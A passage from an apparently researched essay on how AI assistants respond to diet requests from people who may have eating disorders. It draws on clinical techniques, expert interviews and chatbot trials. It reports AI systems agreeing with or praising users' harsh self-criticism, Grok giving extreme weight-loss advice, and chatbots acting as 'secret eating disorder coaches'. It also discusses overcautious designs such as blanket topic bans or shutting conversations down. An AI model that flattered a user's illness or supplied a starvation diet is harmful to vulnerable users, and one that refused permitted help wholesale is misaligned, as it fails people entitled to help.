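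The same formula gives the value of recognising illness perfectly. An assistant that could do this would give healthy people the plan and withhold it from ill ones, avoiding both kinds of loss. An assistant that can't tell them apart incurs an average loss of *p* × *H* if it supplies the plan, or (1 − *p*) × *C* if it declines. Perfect recognition would save it the smaller of these.

For the starvation diet, suppose *C* is 1 unit and *H* is 50. With *p* at 38%, supplying the plan to everyone causes an average loss of 19 units per request, and declining every request causes an average loss of 0.62. Perfect recognition would prevent only that 0.62, so it would hardly improve on declining every request.

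The values change for an ordinary weight-loss plan. Declining does more harm to a healthy person whose doctor has told them to lose weight, so let *C* be 5 units. The plan is also less dangerous to someone who is ill, so let *H* be 20. The threshold is now 20%. If *p* is 15%, the assistant should write the plan, because writing it would do 3 units of harm on average and declining would do 4.25. Perfect recognition would prevent those 3 units, about five times as much harm as it would prevent for the starvation diet.

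Recognising illness therefore matters most for fairly ordinary questions about dieting, and Wang and colleagues found that the models did badly on these. Assistants are better at spotting requests to hide symptoms, but they could safely decline those without knowing whether the user was ill.

As before, redirection lowers the threshold by giving a healthy person part of what she wanted. Suppose that instead of writing the weight-loss plan, the assistant suggests some filling dinners and helps her prepare questions for her doctor, and that this halves her loss to 2.5 units. The threshold falls from 20% to about 11%. At a 15% chance of illness, the assistant should withhold the plan, because the average loss is about 2.1 units if it does and 3 if it supplies the plan.

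The numbers depend on how well the alternative suits the person. If a man needs a specific plan before surgery, general encouragement alone hardly reduces his loss, and the assistant has no good reason to lower its threshold.

### Signs that build up over a conversation

A single message often contains too little information to suggest that someone is ill. Over an hour, someone might ask for a light dinner, then a smaller one, reject every suggestion that contains oil, and finally ask what to tell her flatmate about not eating. Plenty of healthy people do any one of these things, but the combination is more worrying.

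Suppose three of these signs are each three times as common among people who are ill. If the signs are independent, they multiply the odds by 27, and the chance of illness rises from 3% to about 46%. But they probably aren't independent, because a healthy person on a strict diet is also likely to want a smaller dinner and to avoid oil. If the three signs together are only five times as common among ill people, the chance rises to 13%. An assistant that treats each sign as independent evidence will overestimate the chance of illness.

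Long conversations also create more chances for a mistake. If an assistant wrongly suspects illness in 1% of a healthy person's messages, and the mistakes are independent, it will suspect about 40% of healthy people at least once in 50 messages. Real mistakes would tend to fall on the same people, so the true share should be lower. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an assistant withholds diet figures for the rest of the conversation once a user shows signs of disordered eating, so one early mistake could affect every later answer. A company should therefore measure false alarms over whole conversations as well as single messages.

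An assistant could reduce these errors by giving some signs more weight than others. If a user asks how to hide that she isn't eating, the assistant should keep taking that into account even if she changes the subject. An ambiguous remark about feeling full could matter less after she has spent 20 minutes happily planning a birthday cake. The planning doesn't prove that she is well, though, because some people with anorexia cook elaborate meals for others.

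Researchers have little evidence about how well assistants recognise illness from a request. *MINDEVAL* (2025), a test of general mental health support in which one model plays the patient and another the clinician, found that models did worse as conversations got longer, but it didn't focus on eating disorders. Wang and colleagues tried longer conversations in a pilot, but the simulated users drifted from their original questions, so the researchers tested only first replies. Mpathic's conversations come closest to a direct test, and the models did poorly on them.

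### The privacy cost of keeping track

The assistant could collect more evidence if it remembered earlier chats. Someone who asks for a very small dinner every night for a month looks different from someone who asks once, and opening a new chat would no longer hide the pattern. The company would then have a record suggesting that the user has a mental illness, possibly before she has told anyone or realised it herself.

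Many of those records would be wrong. In the earlier example, 97 of the 157 people who asked for a very restrictive plan were well. Declining to write the plan inconveniences each of them slightly, once, but storing a note that they may have an eating disorder could affect how the assistant talks to them about food for years. If several people share an account, a note about a daughter could also change the replies her father gets, and he might work out why.

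Linardon's review lists privacy among the main concerns that clinicians and the public have about using AI for eating disorders. People may confide in a general chatbot without understanding how the company stores what they write, and Linardon notes that these chatbots fall outside the rules that usually govern clinical tools. EU law gives health data special protection, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this protection also covers information that reveals something sensitive indirectly. A company can't avoid the law just by labelling a user "sensitive to diet content" instead of "possible anorexia".

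Tracking could also discourage users from mentioning the illness, as alerts to parents might. The assistant would then have less information about them than if users had been told it would not store what they said.

A reasonable compromise is for an assistant to use the signs in the current conversation and discard its suspicion when the conversation ends. A user who doesn't want to explain every time that she is in recovery could ask the assistant to remember it, and she should be able to see and delete the note. This approach would miss some people whose illness shows only over weeks. It would do little to weaken the assistant's response to requests for a starvation diet, because the assistant can decline to write one without knowing anything about the user.

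## What clinicians do when the illness is asking

A therapist at an eating disorder clinic usually knows that her patient is ill, so she doesn't have to guess as an AI assistant does. She still has to decide how to reply when the patient asks for less food, for secrecy, or for a promise that she won't get fat. In response, clinicians talk about the illness as something separate from the patient and draw out the patient's own reasons to change. They also teach relatives to stop arranging family life around the disorder.

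### Separating the illness from the person

Family-based treatment is the leading treatment for adolescents with eating disorders who are medically stable enough to live at home. Rienecke and Le Grange (2022), in *The five tenets of family-based treatment for adolescent eating disorders*, describe its three phases. In the first, the parents of a child with anorexia make all her decisions about food and usually limit her exercise. In the second, they gradually hand those decisions back as she recovers. In the third, the therapist and family consider her development more generally. Children with bulimia can have more say from the start, because they are more likely to find the illness unwelcome.

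Parents who watch a child refuse dinner every night can start to see her as stubborn and get angry with her. Patients whose parents are critical or hostile do worse in treatment, so therapists ask parents to fight the disorder and stay on their daughter's side. This technique is called externalisation, and some families give the illness a name as part of it. Therapists often compare the disorder to cancer, since no parent would blame a child for a tumour or expect her to will it away.

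In an invented session, a father says his 15-year-old will eat salad only if he buys a low-calorie dressing. The therapist asks what dressing she used to have. "Whatever was in the fridge," he says. "So who is asking for the new one?" the therapist asks. He thinks about it and says he'll buy the old one. His daughter says it's her choice and nobody is listening. "I believe it feels like your choice," the therapist tells her, "and I think eating the old one would frighten you." The therapist then asks the father how he could help at dinner, and he offers to stay at the table until his daughter has finished.

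The therapist never discusses the calories in the dressing. She leaves the father to work out what to do, because he needs confidence in his own judgement when she isn't there. Rienecke and Le Grange advise against giving parents a prescribed meal plan for the same reason. The daughter gets no choice of dressing. Therapists tell parents that asking her to choose would force her into an exhausting argument with the illness, and they consider it kinder for the parents to take over the decision for a while.

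Family-based treatment works better than individual therapy. *Canadian practice guidelines for the treatment of children and adolescents* combines three anorexia trials in which 43 of 90 patients had a good outcome or full remission with family-based treatment, compared with 26 of 89 with individual therapy. That is about one more patient doing well for every five or six treated, though more than half of the family-based group did not achieve either result.

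These trials tested the whole treatment, so they can't show how much externalisation contributes. Rienecke and Le Grange cite research in which therapists' use of externalisation in the third session predicted recovery with 67% accuracy. That accuracy is modest, and families who accept the idea quickly may have been easier to treat anyway. In another study they cite, how closely therapists followed the treatment model was unrelated to weight gain.

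Patients have mixed feelings about externalisation, the practice of attributing their thoughts to an illness. Skolnick, Gledhill and Satherley (2026), in *It Was Something Outside of Me, Controlling Me*, interviewed ten young women aged 15 to 21 who had been treated for anorexia or atypical anorexia as adolescents. Many had resisted externalisation at first. One, called Maya in the study, remembered thinking "these are just my thoughts", and Rosie compared losing the illness to "cutting an arm off". Later, most found that it reduced their guilt and helped their families. Pearl's mother learned not to take cruel remarks as coming from her daughter. But Flora said the technique was useless when she was acutely distressed, and helped only in conversations afterwards.

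The study excluded anyone still in treatment at a specialist service for young people, so it probably missed patients who never accepted the idea. *Processes of change in family therapies for anorexia nervosa*, a review of interview studies, warns that young people can feel unheard when adults attribute all their opinions to anorexia. *We don't really know what else we can do*, a study of parents whose children remained distressed after family therapy, adds that treating recovery as a battle can leave a family exhausted if the child doesn't recover.

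An assistant can't take over anyone's meals, so the trials give it a reason to help a teenager involve her parents but hardly any reason to copy the way therapists talk. *Making Meaning(s) of a Diagnosis* reports that clinic staff sometimes tell patients their "anorexia is talking". Those staff know the patient's diagnosis. An assistant talking to a stranger doesn't, so it could be wrong, and even if it were right she might feel dismissed. She might also be pleased, since Rosie took her own diagnosis as a sign that she was "definitely doing it right".

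The assistant can still keep the distinction in mind without announcing it. It can be firm about the calorie limit and friendly to the person who set it, and if she already talks about the disorder as something separate, it can do the same. It should also be careful about offering choices, because someone who has just been refused a very low-calorie meal plan may find ten alternative dinners harder to face than one.

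### Motivational interviewing

Adults with eating disorders often have no parent who can take charge of their meals, and a therapist who argues with an ambivalent patient may only prompt her to defend the illness. In motivational interviewing, which William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed for people with drug and alcohol problems, the therapist instead listens for the patient's doubts about staying as she is and encourages her to say more about them.

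*The journey from opposition to recovery from eating disorders* lists the therapist's main tools as open questions, affirmations, reflections and summaries. A reflection restates what the patient has said or implied, so that she can hear and correct it. The therapist doesn't push back when the patient resists. *Motivational Interviewing*, a guide to the method in other areas of health, calls this "rolling with resistance" and has the counsellor acknowledge what the person enjoys about the habit.

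Suppose a 26-year-old with anorexia tells her therapist that being thin is the only thing she has ever been good at. The therapist says, "Eating more would mean giving up something you're proud of." The patient agrees, then adds that she's sick of thinking about food all day. The therapist asks, "What would you think about if you weren't thinking about food?" The patient says she used to play the cello but can't concentrate any more. The therapist says it took courage to admit that, then asks her to picture her life in three years if she keeps the eating disorder and if she recovers. At the end, the therapist sums up both the pride and the tiredness, and asks what the patient would like to do this week.

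The question about the future comes from therapists interviewed for *Exploring Therapists' Approaches to Treating Eating Disorders to Inform User-Centric App Design*. One therapist has clients draw a tree, half of which shows where they will be in one, three and five years if they carry on as they are. The therapists also said they could do only so much for a client who resisted change.

The evidence for motivational interviewing is disappointing. *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders* (Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren, 2022) covers 13 randomised trials with 1,322 participants, and results from nine of the trials could be pooled. It reports differences in motivation and symptoms in standard deviations, a scale like Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is small.

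| Outcome | Trials pooled | Difference from comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | 3 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.31 |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 8 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| Body mass index (in BMI points) | 6 | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.14 |

These intervals make a large benefit unlikely but do not rule out a small one. Ten of the 13 trials had a high risk of bias and none had a low risk. *Effectiveness of Motivational Interviewing on adult behaviour change* summarises two earlier reviews and reports that neither found good evidence for using the method with eating disorders. Some clinicians still favour it. *Treatment escalation for people with anorexia nervosa*, for example, favours it while acknowledging the lack of evidence.

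Many patients in the comparison groups were receiving another treatment, often an equally intensive one. The pooled results therefore suggest that motivational interviewing is no better than other therapy, but it could still be better than no treatment. It did better in some trials that compared it with little help. In one, women with binge eating disorder who received motivational interviewing and a self-help book binged less often than women who received only the book. This trial was among those with a high risk of bias.

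Fetahi and colleagues also describe a trial that used text chat, which is closer to what an assistant does. Adults with anorexia had chat sessions based on motivational interviewing, and by the end they were more confident that they could change than patients who had only the usual treatment. The difference had disappeared by the later follow-up.

An assistant that asks good open questions may help someone feel readier to change for a while, but there is no good reason to expect the questions to treat the illness. The method is also particularly risky for an assistant that tends to agree with people. A trained therapist who reflects back a patient's pride in being thin listens for the doubt that often follows and responds to it. An assistant could reflect the pride as fluently but miss the doubt, and end up praising the illness.

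Some counsellors exaggerate the client's position, for instance by saying that a habit seems to have no drawbacks, in the hope that the client will object. An assistant shouldn't try this with someone who may have anorexia, because the person might agree, and could save the sentence and reread it later as permission.

### Reducing accommodation

Relatives often adapt to an eating disorder without deciding to. *A Novel Approach to the Involvement of Loved Ones* gives the example of parents who drive out of their way for the one low-fat yoghurt their child will accept, or let the child eat too little because "at least they are eating something". Clinicians call this accommodation, and they believe it helps the disorder continue even though it calms things down at the time.

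Researchers measure accommodation with a 33-item questionnaire for carers, introduced in *Development and validation of the Accommodation and Enabling Scale for Eating Disorders*. The questionnaire covers five kinds of behaviour, and an assistant could do something similar to each. The examples on the right are invented.

| What relatives do | What an assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Change family routines to suit the disorder | Draft excuses for missing every dinner with friends |
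| Go over the same worries about body and food repeatedly | Tell a user each night that her meal won't make her gain weight |
| Follow her rules for cooking, storing food and cleaning | Write recipes that obey a growing list of banned foods |
| Let her control what everyone eats | Plan a household's shopping around one person's limit |
| Ignore signs of the disorder | Treat a fifth request for a smaller dinner like the first |

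A therapist might help a mother stop repeating reassurance to a daughter who asks at every meal whether the food will make her fat. The mother has been answering "no" a dozen times a night, and each answer helps for a minute or so. In the session they practise another reply. "I can see you're scared," the mother says. "I've answered that one, and I'm not going to answer it again tonight. I'll stay here while you eat." The therapist plays the daughter and asks again, more angrily. The mother repeats that she'll stay, then starts talking about the dog.

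Training of this kind helps carers. *Long-Term Efficacy of the Workshop Vs. Online SUCCEAT* randomly assigned 100 Austrian parents of adolescents with anorexia to a workshop or an online version of the same course. The parents' distress fell by 0.87 standard deviations in the workshop group and 0.65 in the online group, and the improvement lasted a year. Their skills improved more than those of 49 parents whose families were having family therapy, though the researchers hadn't assigned that group at random. But in *Efficacy and cost-effectiveness of a digital guided self-management intervention*, a trial of a programme for patients and carers together, most carers who didn't take part said they had no time.

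It is less clear that accommodation harms patients. Carers who accommodate more tend to be more anxious, depressed and burdened, but that could be because their children are more ill. *A network analysis in adolescent anorexia nervosa* followed 149 patients in Britain and found that more accommodation by the main carer went with a higher body mass index in the patient later on. Parents who buy a yoghurt their child will accept may get more food into the child, at least for a time. The study can't establish this explanation, but its result is a reason not to treat every concession as a mistake.

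For an assistant, the important distinction is probably between concessions that help someone eat and concessions that help her eat less. Suggesting a familiar food on a bad evening could be worthwhile, but cutting the portion again because she asked is harder to defend. The research on accommodation also points to a risk in endless patience. A mother who is asked the same question 12 times gets tired and may eventually go to a clinic because of it, whereas an assistant can keep answering for years without anyone noticing.

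Sometimes a healthy person makes a request shaped by someone else's illness. A worried father might ask for dinners under a certain number of calories because his daughter won't eat anything else. The limit comes from her illness, so an assistant that looked only for signs of illness in the user would miss it. An assistant could ask whether a clinic has given the family any advice, and suggest meals that she ate before she became ill. Assistants may be fairly good at helping parents. A study cited in Linardon's review found that three language models gave generally accurate answers to parents' questions about adolescent anorexia.

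### What 15 experts expect to go wrong

These techniques come from clinics, and most of the trials predate AI assistants. Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 experts on eating disorders about AI, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Most were psychologists, and the group also included a psychiatrist, a dietitian, an activist and two analysts who had studied online communities at the research company Graphika. Some had built digital tools for patients. Others knew little about AI, so the interviewers explained it or asked about social media instead. Winecoff and Klyman sorted the answers into seven categories of risk and sent the experts a draft to correct.

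| Risk | What it includes | Why the experts worry |
|---|---|---|
| General diet and health advice | Calorie estimates, "healthy" weights, ordinary diet plans | Advice that suits most people can be wrong for someone who is ill |
| Encouraging disordered behaviour | Practical help with extreme restriction or other dangerous weight loss | Young people may become ill faster |
| Help with concealment | Advice on keeping symptoms from relatives or clinicians | Families discover the illness later |
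| Thinspiration | Pictures of idealised bodies, glamorous accounts of eating very little | Users can have it made to resemble themselves, without limit |
| Negative beliefs and comparisons | Agreeing with harsh self-criticism, rating someone's looks | Self-criticism helps to maintain the illness |
| Too much focus on the body | Exercises for one body part, relaxation scripts that dwell on it | Attention to a hated body part increases anxiety |
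| Narrow ideas of who gets ill | Pictures or advice that assume patients are thin, white, young women | Other people don't recognise their own illness |

A company that tests its assistant only for openly dangerous advice would miss much of what this table covers. Winecoff and Klyman point out that the first safety benchmark from MLCommons, an industry group, covered eating disorders as a form of self-harm and explicitly left out dieting advice and negative body image. A model could have passed the benchmark and still done badly on the first and fifth rows.

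Some help that looks harmless can be risky. Brittany Matheson, a Stanford psychologist, had to warn the developers of a digital tool not to mention the stomach or thighs in relaxation exercises. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft's team built a chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves, then praised the answer with a prewritten reply. Some users named visible signs of being underweight, and the chatbot praised those too. The team found the problem by reading the conversations and changed the design.

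A common worry was that a model would agree with the user. People with eating disorders often measure themselves against strict standards, and Winecoff and Klyman describe how a model that mirrors a user's mood can join in her self-criticism. Clinicians sometimes avoid group therapy for adolescents because patients may compete to be the sickest. An assistant doesn't compete, but it can praise someone for keeping to a strict goal, perhaps every day.

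The seven categories are best read as a list of things to test, because Winecoff and Klyman didn't measure how often any of them happens. They began recruiting among people they knew, which may have brought in experts with similar outlooks, and they chose not to recruit people for their personal experience of an eating disorder. Their appendix shows single examples from public systems. In one from July 2025, xAI's Grok gave advice on extreme weight loss after the user disclosed an unhealthy goal.

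### Answering the worry behind a calorie question

Savannah Erwin, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Winecoff and Klyman that clinicians try not to have "a logical argument with the illogical nature of an eating disorder". If a patient asks, "Why do I need this many calories?", a clinician might instead remark that she sounds unsure how to nourish herself, and ask what nourishing herself would mean to her.

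An explanation of energy needs probably wouldn't settle the matter for this patient. She could dispute the figure, ask whether it applies to someone of her height, and negotiate. Each answer would keep the conversation on numbers, which she has more practice arguing about than most clinicians. Erwin's reply moves the conversation to her uncertainty, which she may be more willing to explore.

The same reply could be maddening for someone who really wants to know. A woman in recovery may be about to eat when she asks why she needs so much food, and want a reason to keep in mind as she does. Therapists do give patients' families facts of this kind. In family-based treatment, they may describe a wartime experiment in Minnesota, in which underfed healthy men became preoccupied and irritable, to show that starvation itself causes many of the symptoms. An assistant could briefly tell the woman that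 her body is repairing itself, without giving any numbers, and then ask what is making tonight hard. If she then disputes the biology, Erwin's approach is better.

Erwin's patient also has a meal plan, or at least a clinician who knows what she should be eating. When the clinician declines to debate the number, it doesn't change. A user talking to an assistant may have no plan, so a kind question about nourishment leaves her to decide how much to eat.

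### Where the experts disagree

Winecoff and Klyman mention in a footnote that their experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice is ever more helpful than harmful, but don't say how many took each side. Christine Peat, who directs a national centre on eating disorders, described a user who asks how to lose 20 pounds and gets an answer based on official guidance. The answer could be sound, but the assistant lacks information about who is reading it. Aaron Flores, the dietitian, went further and said many things people believe about weight loss are "not effective at all".

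The medical programmes for type 2 diabetes described earlier suggest that weight-loss treatment can be worthwhile when someone has checked the patient. Peat objects that nobody has checked an AI assistant's user. The assistant can partly address this by discussing meals, sleep and medical reasons before targets, but it can't examine anyone, so some of the disagreement will remain however carefully companies write their rules.

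Richard Lopez, a psychologist at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, worried about a young person who vents to a tool about how terrible she is and has her thinking mirrored back. He said the tool should "just stop working at that point". Psychologists call such shared brooding co-rumination, and it can leave people feeling worse. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models never to quit a conversation about someone's mental health.

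Lopez is right that silence is better than agreeing with a user that she is disgusting. But someone who has just written that she is worthless may take a sudden silence as confirmation. Winecoff and Klyman suggest designing systems that gently challenge what a user says about herself, much as therapists help patients question harsh thoughts. A model that can do this doesn't have to shut down, though Lopez's rule may be the safest option for one that can only mirror the user. Either approach requires the system to detect the spiral, which is difficult because each message may look harmless and emotion-detection software is unreliable.

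Erin McAweeney of Graphika raised a different concern, that removing everything would mean "taking away really important harm reduction content as well". Such content could keep a person safer while she is still ill. Few people want platforms to remove everything, so McAweeney's point is strongest against crude filters and topic bans. An assistant that refused to discuss eating disorders at all would make the same mistake. Like the earlier argument for harm reduction, her point supports warning a user about dangerous symptoms but not writing her a meal plan.

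### What therapists now see in practice

Clinicians have begun to describe patients who use chatbots to stay ill. In September 2026 Kaitlin Slaven, a psychologist at a chain of American treatment centres, told a Baltimore television station that parents may have no idea it is happening. Eating Recovery Center's summary of the interview, *Parents may not know* (2026), says psychologists are warning of children who use chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach". A company that sells treatment has an interest in alarming parents, and a television interview can't show how common the behaviour is. But Slaven's warning matches what Winecoff and Klyman's experts expected a year earlier.

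Clinicians also disagree with some of their patients about whether to use chatbots at all. In Psychiatric Times (2025), Allen Frances and his co-author advise people with eating disorders to avoid chatbots for now, partly because they are "never judgmental, confronting, or reality testing". But many people already use them. A 2025 survey that Linardon cites found that the public used language models for education and self-help with eating disorders, while clinicians mostly used them for paperwork.

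The two groups may therefore see the technology behave quite differently. A therapist who uses an assistant to tidy her notes won't discover how it responds to someone who wants to skip breakfast. The Verge's *AI chatbots are helping hide eating disorders and making deepfake 'thinspiration'* reports that researchers want clinicians to try the popular tools and ask patients how they use them. This seems sensible and takes little effort. If a patient shows her therapist a chatbot's meal plan, they can also talk about what she asked for.

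### What a clinician has and an assistant lacks

Clinicians can leave a question unanswered because they have other ways to find out how the patient is and to act on what they find. When a patient says "I've been eating fine," a clinician can check in ways that an assistant reading the same sentence usually cannot.

The clinician knows the patient's history and may remember that the patient said the same thing before her last admission. An assistant usually has only the current conversation, or notes from earlier ones if the user chose to keep them.

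A clinician can also take measurements. In family-based treatment, the therapist weighs the adolescent at the start of every session and shows the family the chart, so they begin with a fact they don't have to argue about. A doctor can order blood tests and check the patient's heart, and the results may reveal a danger the patient can't feel. An assistant has to rely on what the user says, and a user who is hiding the illness will say everything is normal.

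Winecoff and Klyman note that clinicians also use tone and body language, along with history, to judge whether a question about diet reflects an ordinary interest in health. A typed "fine" doesn't show whether the person paused before answering. Voice assistants can detect a pause but can't yet interpret it reliably.

A clinician will see the patient again, so she can correct mistakes. If an adolescent hasn't gained weight by about the fourth session of family-based treatment, the therapist can reconsider the approach, because early weight gain predicts a good outcome. An assistant rarely learns what happened after its advice, and a user may stop writing whether they starved or recovered.

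Finally, a clinician has some **authority to act**. She can call the parents or arrange a hospital bed, and in an emergency doctors may be able to treat a patient against her will. This authority has limits. Rienecke and Le Grange describe parents who want to send a dangerously underweight child to summer camp. The therapist should tell them firmly that this is a bad idea, but the decision is theirs. If they go ahead, the therapist helps them arrange for someone at the camp to eat with the child and weigh her. An assistant can give the same warning and could suggest the same arrangements, but it can't call the camp to check whether anyone is following them.

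Someone is also responsible for the clinician's mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment*, 22 eating disorder and AI professionals discussed using AI in treatment and raised responsibility as one of the difficulties. They wanted people to oversee the AI. Nobody provides that oversight when someone consults a general assistant alone.

These differences make some clinical techniques unsafe for an assistant to copy. A therapist can agree with a patient for a moment, or let her argue for staying ill, because the therapist will weigh her and see her again the next week, and can find out then whether it was a mistake. An assistant can't check afterwards, so it has to be more careful with its sympathy and firmer about the plan. But it can follow most of the advice given to relatives, who don't have blood tests either. Like a parent at mealtimes, it can decline to bargain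 over portions, stop repeating reassurance and stay kind when the user is angry.

Comparing an assistant with a good therapist also assumes that the user could have one. Winecoff and Klyman's experts described a widening gap between the need for specialist care and the supply of clinicians who can provide it. For a woman on a waiting list, the alternative to the assistant is an evening alone or a pro-ana forum. We can't tell from the trials of clinical techniques whether the assistant would be better for her than either.

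## Do redirection and supportive chatbots do better than refusal?

Redirection helps only if someone who asks for a restrictive plan will accept something else and be better off for it. Researchers have tried alternatives such as comments from strangers, advertisements, short courses and chatbots with people who have eating disorders or who look for pro-anorexia content. The results range from modest benefit to apparent harm, and none of these studies compared an alternative with a plain refusal to supply the plan.

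### Comments and advertisements

In the Flickr study described earlier, people who posted pro-anorexia pictures were less likely to stop if recovery supporters commented on their pictures (46% stopped, compared with 61% of those who got no such comments). Yom-Tov and colleagues counted people as having stopped if they posted nothing related to anorexia for at least three months but kept posting other pictures, so anyone who left the site didn't count. Users who stopped after comments from recovery supporters also took about three months longer to stop.

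This comparison is weaker evidence of a backfire than it seems. The paper's summary gives 61% as the rate among users who received no comments from recovery supporters, but its detailed results give the same figure as the rate after comments from other pro-anorexia users. If the detailed results are right, the study compared criticism with encouragement and can't show what would have happened without any comments. Users could also delete comments, so the data probably miss the ones they disliked most. In a second analysis, recent comments from recovery supporters were associated with slightly more pro-anorexia posting, but more such comments over a user's whole history were associated with less.

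Yom-Tov, Brunstein-Klomek and colleagues later tried a less confrontational approach, reported in *Inducing Behavioral Change in Seekers of Pro-Anorexia Content Using Internet Advertisements* (2018). For about three weeks in 2016, they ran advertisements on Bing aimed at Americans who searched for eating disorders or pro-anorexia terms. They wrote ten short texts, each of which could send people to the National Eating Disorders Association, the National Institute of Mental Health or a pro-anorexia forum. They chose that forum because their earlier research had linked it to less harmful searches than other pro-anorexia sites. Bing showed the advertisements 25,554 times, and people clicked on them 217 times.

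The researchers then checked whether people who saw the advertisements, clicked or not, had started or stopped searching for certain topics.

| What people saw | People | Pro-anorexia searches | Self-harm searches | Treatment searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements for the forum | 87 | Down 34% | Down 37% | Up |
| Advertisements for the two official sites | 1,676 | Down 15% | Down 3% | Down |
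| None of these advertisements | 10,000 | Up 57% | Up 4% | Up, but less than in the forum group |

Pro-anorexia searches, the main measure, fell in both groups that saw the advertisements. But people who saw advertisements for the official sites also searched less for treatment. People who saw more of the advertisements searched slightly more about suicide. They may already have been more distressed, because anyone who kept searching for pro-anorexia terms would have seen more advertisements.

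The forum's apparent success is no reason for an assistant to send anyone to a pro-anorexia site. If chance had divided people equally among the three destinations, nearly 600 would have seen advertisements for the forum, so something else must have affected who saw which advertisement. Bing's bidding system also helped decide who saw any advertisements. The forum might have appeared to succeed because people who liked it could return directly, without searching again. Yom-Tov and colleagues think this is unlikely because treatment searches rose in that group, but those searches also rose among people who saw no advertisements. The trial recorded only searches, so nobody knows whether anyone ate differently.

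Tone seems to have affected whether people clicked. Advertisements that took a negative view of eating disorders got fewer clicks, and the researchers recommend accepting people's ambivalence instead of pressing them to change. They list an advertisement asking readers whether they wanted to be thinner as one of the most effective, but in their statistical model it seems to have been associated with more pro-anorexia searches. An assistant that offers a user other ways to get thin could make the same mistake.

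### Help pages and short courses

*Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* reports that when researchers searched for "anorexia" and "bulimia", TikTok and Tumblr hid all results and offered help instead. TikTok directed them to its own page on eating disorders and to the charity Beat, and Tumblr listed American organisations. Instagram responded to "eating disorders" with the same general page it showed for suicide and self-harm. These pages are much like a full refusal with a helpline number, so it would be useful to know what people do after seeing one.

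The closest evidence comes from research on self-harm. For *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,294 people, 95% of whom had harmed themselves. Half thought the platforms' restrictions made social media safer, and 79% thought restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. Marchant and colleagues note that nobody has fully evaluated the platforms' help messages or other safety features.

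Platforms can offer more than a phone number. Since 2021, some Tumblr users who searched for mental health topics have also received a message from a chatbot, run by the non-profit Koko, that could direct them to a course lasting five to eight minutes. Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, counted 6,179 completed courses in about a year. People who finished either of two courses on low mood and stress felt much less hopeless straight afterwards (*d* > 0.8). But completion rates ranged from only about 25% to 57%, and the researchers had no outcomes for people who gave up. They also had no comparison group, and none of the courses was about eating.

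*Evaluating change in body image concerns following a single session digital intervention* (2023) tested a body image course on people who had used search terms related to eating disorders on a social media platform. Over two months, 525 people followed a link to the course and finished it. Their satisfaction with their bodies improved (*d* = 0.54), as did their motivation to change their body image (*d* = 0.28). These results also compare only people who finished, before and after the course. They show that some people who search for this material will accept a body image course instead, but not how many will or how long the benefit lasts.

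### Scripted chatbots

That course was a shortened version of Tessa, the chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association later shut down. The original Tessa was a scripted chatbot, meaning that software chose among replies people had written in advance. It took women through eight conversations of about ten minutes each, based on an online course in cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits.

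*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) reports a trial that randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot Tessa or join a waiting list. Their average age was 21, according to MDedge, a medical news site. Worry about weight and shape fell more among women who used Tessa than among those on the waiting list (*d* = 0.20 at three months and 0.19 at six). Their overall eating disorder symptoms also fell more at three months (*d* = 0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. Tessa made no difference to depression, anxiety or how far the women accepted thinness as an ideal.

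Compared with women on the waiting list, women who used Tessa had about twice the odds of remaining free of an eating disorder at six months. That can be a smaller change than it sounds. If 80% of the women on the waiting list had stayed well, the trial's odds ratio of 2.13 would mean just under 90% in the Tessa group, which would still be a valuable result for such a cheap program. But the women on the waiting list got no program, so the trial shows that Tessa was better than nothing for women at risk. It doesn't show how Tessa would affect someone who is already ill and wants to stay that way.

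A second scripted chatbot, ED ESSI, has helped people who were already ill. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 60 people in Australia who were waiting for eating disorder treatment. Half spent 30 minutes with the chatbot, and the other half received links to information sheets on the same subjects. On a symptom scale from 0 to 6, the chatbot group's average fell from 4.0 to 3.1 over three months, and the other group's fell from 4.0 to 3.7. By then, 28 of the 30 in the chatbot group had started treatment, compared with 21 of 30 in the other group.

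This study comes closest to comparing redirection with a refusal that ends with a factsheet. Treatment doesn't explain all of the benefit, because the chatbot group was already ahead after one month, when almost equal numbers in each group had started treatment. The difference in how many people started treatment is less convincing. Everyone who hadn't started gave cost as a reason, and the groups were so small that a few more people short of money in one group could account for much of the gap. Participants also knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms. All of them had already asked for treatment, unlike many people who ask an assistant for a starvation diet.

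*Effects of Chatbot Components to Facilitate Mental Health Services Use* suggests that following up with people matters more than a persuasive conversation. Fitzsimmons-Craft, Rackoff and colleagues ran a trial with 205 people who weren't in treatment and whose answers to an online questionnaire indicated an eating disorder. They randomly varied which of four features each person's chatbot had: information about eating disorders, motivational interviewing, personal recommendations for services, and repeated check-ins. Only the check-ins made people more likely to use mental health services.

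People who got motivational interviewing rated the chatbot as more helpful, but their readiness to change declined more than that of people who didn't get it. A company that judged its assistant by user ratings would therefore have kept motivational interviewing despite the larger decline. The result also makes redirection look harder for an ordinary assistant, which usually replies once and doesn't follow up a week later.

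*Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only three chatbots for eating disorders or body image have shown benefits in randomised trials. Two are Tessa and ED ESSI, and the third is Topity, which researchers tested in *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents’ Body Image and Mental Health*. All three are special-purpose programs. JEM, another scripted chatbot, got high ratings from 230 users who chose to fill in a survey, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure eating disorder symptoms.

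### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

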